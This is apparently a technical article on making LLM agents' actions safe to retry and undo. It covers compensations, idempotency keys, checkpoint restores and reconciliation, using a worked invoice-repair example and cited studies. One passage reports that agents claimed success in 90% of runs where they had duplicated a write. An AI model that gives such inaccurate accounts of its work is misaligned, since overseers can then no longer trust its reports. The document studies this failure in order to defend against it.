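In Restate's and Cloudflare's designs, a programmer writes each compensation beforehand, so somebody has to foresee what the agent might do. SagaLLM instead uses language models to plan the work and create the compensations along with it. It records the data itself, a log of every operation with the reasons for it, and the dependencies between operations. If something fails, it follows the dependencies to identify which steps need compensating.

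Chang and Geng's experiments show why the log matters. In March 2025, they gave four language models scheduling problems that changed partway through. In one, friends had to run errands and reach a wedding by 3 p.m., and at 1 p.m. an accident tripled travel times around the airport. DeepSeek R1's new plan had Pat, a driver, leave for the airport after 1 p.m., though under the original schedule Pat had arrived there by 12:40. In another, a flight delay disrupted plans for a family dinner, and Claude 3.7's new plan left the oven unattended, which the instructions had forbidden.

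A model making the same kind of error on Thursday might plan a repair as if the invoices had not gone out. SagaLLM addresses this by recording completed actions in an immutable log outside the model. But its experiments dealt with schedules rather than bookings or payments, and it reports no success rate for compensations. Newer models may also plan much better than these four did.

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) criticises SagaLLM for relying on a model to choose the compensating tool and find its inputs. The paper's system, RAC, first looks for a declared pair, such as "book flight" and "cancel flight", in the tool's MCP description. If there is none, it checks the definitions the developer supplied, and it asks a model only as a last resort. A declared pair also needs a rule for finding the inputs. To cancel a flight, for instance, RAC takes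 the confirmation number from the booking tool's reply.

When a tool fails, RAC retries if the fault looks temporary, then has a model look for an alternative, and finally compensates for the completed actions. On complex problems, RAC was at least 1.5 times as efficient as recovery planned by a language model, in both running time and the amount of text the model processed, and in some cases more than eight times as efficient. These figures don't show whether the repairs were correct.

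When RAC can't find a compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. This default is risky because an email tool with no declared compensation would count as harmless. Perera and colleagues call the assumption a simplification that may need more work. Waghmare and Sufi's classifier instead treats an unknown tool as irreversible. For business data, it would be safer to stop and ask a person when no compensation is found.

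RAC's log survives the run, so its record of inputs and outputs could still help on Thursday. However, its rollback procedure goes through every completed action in the log, so the company would need to add a way to select only the five invoices.

Compensations for common actions such as invoices, bookings and payments are worth writing in advance, because there are few of them and a mistake in one is expensive. A model is more useful for work that varies, such as drafting 12 letters that each reflect what the customer has been told. A person can read the letters before they go out.

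### Testing an inverse action

A company should test a compensation before relying on it, no matter who wrote it. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for agents that modify their own prompts, tools and settings. In its round-trip test, the software saves the relevant old values, makes the change, runs the inverse action and compares the result with the original state. It then repeats this from many different starting states.

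Suppose an agent sets a time limit to 60 seconds. The inverse action has to restore the old limit if it was 30 seconds, or delete the new setting if there was no limit before. An inverse tested only with an existing limit could fail when there was none.

Sah and colleagues had the model gpt-oss-120b write changes and their inverses for 600 tasks. The change worked as intended in 478 tasks, but the inverse failed the round-trip tests in 197 of those (41%). Giving the model feedback and up to four repair attempts fixed none of the 197.

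Much of the problem was that the model lacked suitable commands. The basic set could restore things like settings and prompts, but not files or the order in which components run. Even a purpose-built program with information hidden from the model could repair only 48 of the 197 using the basic commands. With a larger set of commands, the model repaired 180. Showing the model exactly which values were still wrong also helped. It then repaired 38 of the program's 48 with the basic commands.

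Testing more starting states makes the results more trustworthy but rejects more inverses that would have worked. In a further 300 tasks, raising the number of states used during development from 2 to 20 cut the observed rate of false passes from 16.8% to zero and the share of successful repairs from 49.7% to 35.0%.

Restoring saved copies worked more often than inverse actions where both were possible. When a later change was in a different part of the system, restoring a copy of only the affected parts worked in all 300 tests, compared with 243 for EvoUndo. When the later change was in the same part, restoring a copy worked in 159 tests and EvoUndo in 131. These results support restoring the payment terms from saved values and using compensation only for effects that no saved copy can undo.

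EvoUndo doesn't cover outside services, so its success rates are little evidence of how well compensation with credit notes would work. Its method would still work on a test version of the billing system. The company could create invoices that are unpaid, partly paid, fully paid, already cancelled or from a closed month, and run the same compensation on each. The credit note is supposed to remain, so the company can't require the final state to match the original. It can instead check rules, as in Korth and colleagues' weaker standards, such as that the customer owes the right amount and that at most one invoice for the goods is open.

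### When a compensation fails

Suppose each of the five invoices needs one compensation, and each compensation succeeds 98% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all five succeed is 0.98⁵, or about 90%, so about one repair in ten would leave at least one invoice uncorrected. At the same rate, the chance that the compensations for all 12 emails succeed is about 78%.

Retrying helps if the cause of a failure is temporary, such as an overloaded server. If half of the failures are temporary, enough retries would raise the success rate of each compensation to 99% and the chance of correcting all five invoices to 95%. Retrying won't fix the other failures, which have lasting causes such as a closed customer account.

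Compensations often fail together. If the billing system is down, for example, all five fail. This is easier to notice than one missing credit note, and retrying later may fix them all.

Compensations may be retried, so Restate recommends making them safe to repeat and able to handle the case where the thing they are meant to remove no longer exists. In Cloudflare's example, the refund has its own idempotency key, separate from the original payment's. arc42's *Saga Pattern* warns that a step that appears to have timed out may succeed later, so that a charge arrives after its refund.

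Cloudflare's software stops running the remaining compensations if one still fails after its retries. With five unrelated invoices and no retries, stopping at the first failure would leave an average of 0.29 invoices uncorrected, compared with 0.10 if the software continued. Kavitha and colleagues' example of doing the same job by hand continues after a failure and alerts an engineer to each one.

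The steps for a single customer do depend on each other, so there the software should stop:

1. Check that the customer hasn't paid the invoice and that nobody has already cancelled it.
2. Check that the customer's terms on record are 30 days again.
3. Issue the credit note.
4. Issue the new invoice.
5. Send the explanation with both documents.

If the software skipped the second step and the terms were still wrong, the new invoice would give the customer 60 days again. The email comes last because nobody can recall it, and it should describe only corrections that have gone through.

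A compensation does the most harm if it fails after issuing the credit note but before issuing the new invoice. The books then show that the customer owes nothing, which is worse for the company than a late due date. Korth and colleagues require a compensation to finish once it has started, and the database to resume it after a crash. Software can enforce this within one database, but if the new invoice depends on an outside service that keeps rejecting the request, a person has to finish the job.

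When a compensation fails, the person handling it needs to know which steps succeeded, what error the service returned, what the customer has already received and how soon the problem will matter. Someone who sees only "Compensation failed" might start again from the beginning and issue a second credit note.

### What compensation cannot reach

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* compares agent recovery systems from 2026 and finds that, once an effect has been released, they all depend on what the outside service allows. Korth and colleagues exclude actions such as dispensing cash. Tallam recommends deciding in advance which actions a company can compensate for fully, partly or not at all, and requiring explicit authorisation for those it can't.

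Disclosure is the clearest example of an effect that cannot be erased. If an agent emails one customer's prices to another, the company can apologise and ask the recipient to delete the message, but the recipient still knows the prices. The 60-day email is less serious because customers learned only about their own terms.

Customers may also have made decisions based on the changed data. For example, a customer may have placed a larger order because the agent's change gave them two months to pay. The company can offer to cancel the order, but it can't know what the customer would otherwise have bought or whether they turned down another supplier.

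Some compensations work only if the other side agrees. If an agent pays the wrong supplier, the company may have to ask for the money back. A customer with an invoice due in 60 days may refuse a new one with an earlier due date. Whether the company can insist depends on the contract and the law that applies to it.

Insisting on the earlier due date may not be worthwhile. If borrowing costs the company 8% a year, waiting another 30 days for $4,000 costs about $26, probably less than the staff time needed to argue about it. The company could let that customer keep the 60 days for this invoice and apply the usual terms from the next one. It should record that decision with the invoice, or the next check against the contracts will report the due date as an error and someone may try to correct it again.

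## Retrying and restarting without repeating effects

A program starts the repair on Friday. It requests the third replacement invoice from the billing system, waits 30 seconds and gets no reply. If it sends the request again, the customer may receive two invoices for the same goods, but if it doesn't, the customer may receive none.

### What a missing reply can mean

A program that sends the billing system a request to create an invoice can get the same timeout in three cases. The request may never have reached the system, so no invoice exists. The system may have created and committed the invoice, and only the confirmation got lost. Or the request may still be in a queue, and the invoice will appear in a minute or an hour.

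To avoid a mistake, it can label the request so that the billing system recognises a repeat, check whether the invoice exists before asking again, or record the outcome as unknown and have someone compare the records later.

### Labelling the request

An idempotency key is a label that the program creates before it first attempts a request and sends with every attempt. The first time the service receives the key, it carries out the request and saves the result. If the key arrives again, the service returns the saved result instead of, for example, creating a second invoice.

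The protection has limits that vary between services. Stripe saves the first result even if it is a server error, so repeating the request with the same key returns the same error. Stripe can delete keys once they are 24 hours old, after which it treats a repeat as a new request. If the program's request times out on Friday afternoon and someone repeats it on Monday morning, the key may no longer prevent a duplicate. Many services don't accept keys. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, by Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, proposes a common way of sending keys over the web, but it was still a working draft in October 2026.

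Keys also rely on the second request being the same as the first. An ordinary program can resend the same request, but an agent's model writes it again, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that a key derived from the original may then not match. Suppose the software calculates the key from the request's contents. The first attempt includes the note "Replaces invoice 801" and the second "Corrected version of invoice 801". The keys differ, so the service creates two invoices. The same happens if the model makes up a new key for the second attempt. If it keeps the key but changes the note, Stripe returns an error, which at least prevents the duplicate.

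A key calculated from the contents can also block a legitimate request. If a customer places two identical orders for $4,000, both invoices may get the same key, and the second will never go out. A key based on the purpose of the request, such as "replacement for invoice 801", is safer. Ordinary software, not the model, should store that key with the finished request and resend both unchanged.

### How often agents recover from a lost reply

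The group that built EvoUndo, the test for inverse actions, has also measured recovery from lost replies. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) ran each task once normally and once with a fault in which the service committed the write but the confirmation never arrived. They then calculated how often the agent recovered from the fault on tasks it had completed in the normal run, which separates poor recovery from an inability to do the task.

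The main study tested two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, on 12 simulated tasks, such as renewing a subscription or making a wire transfer. Its 2,880 paired trials covered two agent frameworks and three recovery methods. The agents succeeded in 83.54% of the normal runs, but in those cases they recovered from the fault only 46.72% of the time. The simplest recovery method, repeating the call up to three times, duplicated an effect in 53.33% of its trials.

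Attaching keys raised recovery from 42.77% to 53.49%, a difference that could be due to chance with only 12 tasks. Duplicates still occurred in 45.42% of the trials, because only three of the 12 services supported the keys. Recovery rose from 40% to 100% for the subscription service, which was one of the three.

Sah and colleagues repeated the study with two larger hosted models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. With these models, the agent recovered in 33.20% of cases when it attached keys that most services ignored. After the researchers made all 12 services recognise keys, recovery reached 97.24%, with no duplicates in 960 trials. Most of the remaining failures came from errors at the model's provider before the agent had called any tool. The services stored keys only for the length of a run, so the test didn't cover keys that expire.

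The researchers also varied the moment of the fault in four tasks that involve several changes. The table gives the hosted models' recovery rates.

| Method | Fault before the write | Fault midway | Reply lost after the write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the call | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Repeat it with a key | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Keep a local journal, then repeat | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check first | 77% | 26% | 75% |

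If the call hasn't changed anything yet, repeating it is safe and the method hardly matters. When a fault interrupted a write with several steps, three of the methods never recovered, and checking first recovered 25.89% of the time. All of those recoveries came from one task, in which the agent could see that a new cloud service already existed and only had to direct traffic to it. In another task, a leftover lock file blocked Git, and checking how far the work had got didn't remove the file. A key prevents one call from running twice, but it can't finish a half-completed change, so the company needs a separate record for each credit note and each new invoice.

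The journal did little better than plain repetition because it was stored on the agent's side, where it could record that the agent had sent a request but not whether the service had committed it.

In another test of lost replies on all 12 tasks, checking before retrying succeeded every time the normal run had. But the write had always gone through in that test, so skipping the retry was always safe, and the software skipped it whenever it couldn't find out what had happened. If the request had never arrived, skipping the retry would have left the customer without an invoice.

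### When checking first fails

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models in 25,930 runs on simulated services for billing, email and similar work. After an ordinary lost reply, the six strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, duplicated the write in only 0.5% of runs because they nearly always checked before trying again.

When the original request was still on its way, the same six models duplicated the write in 56% of runs. Typically, the agent checked, found nothing and sent the request again, and then both requests went through. GPT-6 Astra did best, partly because it sometimes asked a person instead of retrying, but it still duplicated the write in 25% of runs.

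Li proves that checking alone can't solve this problem. A request may be lost, or it may be stuck in a queue. Until a queued request runs, every check gives the same result in both cases. An agent that always completes the task when the request is lost must eventually send it again. If the queue is slow enough, the agent will also resend a queued request, and the write will happen twice.

A known limit on the delay would solve the problem, because the agent could wait until that limit had passed and then check. When every delayed request took 90 seconds, a two-minute wait led to the right result in 99% of runs. Delays that varied between 40 seconds and two hours were much harder to deal with:

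| Method | Completed without duplicates | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Agent decides for itself | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait an hour, then check | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Every service accepts keys | 92% | 0.9 minutes |

Across a wider set of faults, letting every service accept keys reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%. Agents attached a key in 98% of the runs without special instruction. When the original request was still on its way, none of the 432 retries that reused its key caused a duplicate. In two cases the agent changed the key, for example by adding "retry1" to it, and both retries caused a duplicate.

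Keys are also the only protection if the network delivers the same request twice. The agent receives a normal confirmation, so it has no reason to check for a duplicate. With the strongest models, 74% of these runs ended with one.

Giving a model a way to check whether a write went through can even lead to more duplicates. The strongest models duplicated 13% of the writes they couldn't check, compared with 28% or more of the unprotected writes they could. They usually asked a person about writes they couldn't check, but for the others they relied on a list that didn't yet show the latest writes. The company should have its program query the billing records directly, not a search index that may be minutes behind.

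A business should also check whether its software repeats failed requests before the agent sees the error, as many programming libraries do by default. In the tests, these automatic retries reduced the share of tasks completed without duplicates from 72% to 50%, because the duplicate already existed by the time the agent could check.

Li's instructions explicitly required every action to happen exactly once. Without that requirement, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that an immediate check could have resolved, mostly among the weaker models.

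### Reconciling unknown outcomes

An agent's report won't reveal most duplicates. In 90% of the runs that produced a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. The company therefore needs to compare what it meant to do with what the billing system did.

This is easier if the program never records a timeout as a failure. It marks the request "unknown" and holds back the steps that depend on it, such as the email to the customer. It then looks for invoices that name the old invoice they replace:

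- If it finds one, it saves the number and continues.
- If it finds none and the service still remembers the key, it sends the stored request again with that key.
- If it finds none and the key may have expired, it asks the billing company whether the original request could still run.
- If it finds two, someone cancels one with a credit note.

A second comparison the next morning would catch invoices that arrived late.

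### Restoring the agent doesn't restore the payment

A crash can also lead an agent to repeat an action. Agent software often saves checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's context and progress, and restores the latest one after a failure. Restoring a checkpoint changes nothing outside the agent, so a payment made after the checkpoint still stands, but the agent no longer has a record of it and may pay again. In a small test in *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), agents duplicated a payment in 10 of 10 trials with a restore and in none of 10 without one.

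The paper proposes keeping a log of released effects outside the checkpoint. After a restore, software compares each new call with the log before it runs:

1. If the call has the same purpose as an earlier one, the software returns the recorded reply and doesn't run the call again.
2. If the purpose has changed, for instance because the payment now goes to someone else, the software blocks the call until someone explicitly chooses to start a new line of work.
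3. If the call relies on a permission that the agent has already used up, the software warns the agent before it tries.

A language model would compare the requests, because request numbers and times change between attempts while the amount and the recipient shouldn't. Zheng and colleagues haven't built this defence yet, and acknowledge that the model could misjudge a call. Fixed rules are probably enough for invoices. A program can treat two requests as the same if they replace the same old invoice, however the agent words them.

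As with undo records, a crash between a call and its log entry could leave a gap in the log, so the software should write an entry before each call and add the result afterwards. An entry without a result means the outcome is unknown, and the software can then reconcile it.

### What agent frameworks do when they resume

*Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) tested whether the July 2026 versions of five frameworks prevent repeated effects, using scripted steps instead of a language model. A separate ledger counted how often each effect actually happened.

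| Framework | Completed work after a resume |
|---|---|
| LangGraph | Ran once if the run had paused for approval, but ran again after a crash |
| CrewAI | Ran again, although the documentation for its checkpoints promises that it won't |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Ran again in one pattern, as the documentation warns, and once in another |
| pydantic-graph | Ran once, but after a crash in the middle of a step the run couldn't resume at all |
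| AutoGen AgentChat | Ran once in the restore that Khan tested |

CrewAI's duplicate would be particularly hard to notice because the framework rebuilt its state from the beginning after the restore, so its own counter ended on the correct value. Only the ledger showed that the step had run twice. If that step had created an invoice, the customer would have received two while the agent's records looked right.

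An approval can also take effect more than once. In LangGraph, when several processes resumed the same paused run at about the same time, each carried out the approved step. With 16 processes, one approval produced 16 effects in each of ten repetitions. The approval remained usable until the approved step finished, so a slow step leaves more time for a second click or a second server to trigger it again. Khan fixed this by making each process claim the approval in a shared database before running anything. One process then succeeded, and the others received an error.

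Khan also returned to the same saved pause in LangGraph and answered "no" after an earlier "yes", but the run continued as if the answer had been "yes" again. A manager who wants to withdraw an approval in such a system should stop the run rather than just change the answer.

These results apply to particular versions and could change with the next update. A company can repeat the basic test by stopping the agent's process just after a write to a test system, restarting it and counting the writes.

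### What to tell the restarted agent

A restarted agent that knows nothing about the failed attempt may repeat the mistake. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that, when stuck, can return its context and files to an earlier point. It keeps a short summary of what it tried, with details such as which assumptions turned out to be wrong.

With GPT-5.4, this raised success on 82 long engineering tasks to 87.8%, compared with 62.2% for an agent that simply carried on. Both incomplete versions did worse than that agent. Success was 51.2% without the summary and 43.9% with the summary but without restoring the files.

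The summary should not repeat everything the agent believed before the restart. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, let four kinds of information survive:

- the goal of the task
- facts about the environment that remain useful, such as how a tool behaves
- what earlier attempts achieved, marked as history
- why the last attempt failed, and under what conditions

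The notes leave out claims about the current state, because the rollback may have made those claims false. On simulated science experiments, the model DeepSeek-V3 succeeded in 76.75% of tasks when the state was restored and these notes were kept, compared with 70.48% with notes alone and 69.37% with restoration alone. But with a newer model, Qwen3.8-27B, a method that only kept notes did slightly better than the combination on one of the three sets of tasks.

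Both studies mainly used environments that the researchers could restore. Zhuang and colleagues note that their system can't undo effects outside the agent's files. It doesn't repeat effects from before the restored point, because it reads those results from a log. But if the agent created an invoice after that point, the invoice still exists and the restored agent has no record of it, unless the summary mentions it.

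The advice to drop claims about the current state needs an exception for such effects. "The new invoice exists" is still true after the agent restarts, and if the notes leave it out, the agent may create a duplicate. The software should build a list of released effects from the log, check it against the billing system, and add it to the agent's notes, instead of relying on the agent to list them.

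### Reissuing the five invoices once each

The company can now plan Friday's repair so that a lost reply or a crash won't produce a sixth invoice. Before the first call, a program creates a table with one row for each wrong invoice. Each row contains two finished requests, one for the credit note and one for the replacement, and each request has its own key. The database allows only one row per old invoice, so restarting the program can't add a second row for the same invoice.

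For each row, the program marks the credit note as "sent", sends it, and saves the credit note's number when the reply arrives. It then does the same for the replacement. The agent may help draft the explanation to the customer, but it doesn't write the requests.

Suppose the program crashes while it is waiting for the third replacement. Apart from 801 and 839, the numbers in this table are new:

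| Old invoice | Credit note | Replacement | After the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 801 | Issued | 839 | Nothing to do |
| 804 | Issued | 840 | Nothing to do |
| 807 | Issued | Sent, no reply | Look for a replacement, then resend with the same key if there is none |
| 812 | Not started | Not started | Check the current state and begin |
| 815 | Not started | Not started | Check the current state and begin |

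An agent that takes part in the restart should receive this table and a short note: the goal is one replacement for each of the five invoices, the last attempt stopped at 807 because no reply arrived, and only the program may send requests to the billing system. If the manager's approval covers the whole repair, the program claims it once in the shared database so a second copy of the program can't start from the first row.

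When all five rows are complete, the program counts the documents in the billing system. Each old invoice should have one credit note and one replacement with 30 days to pay. A unique row in the company's own table can't guarantee this, because any duplicate would be in the billing system.

The emails need a different rule, because many mail services don't accept keys and a sent message may take a while to appear in the sent folder. If the program can't determine whether an explanation was sent, it is reasonable to send it again. Reading it twice takes a customer only a few seconds, but a customer who never receives it has two invoices and a credit note and doesn't know which amount to pay.
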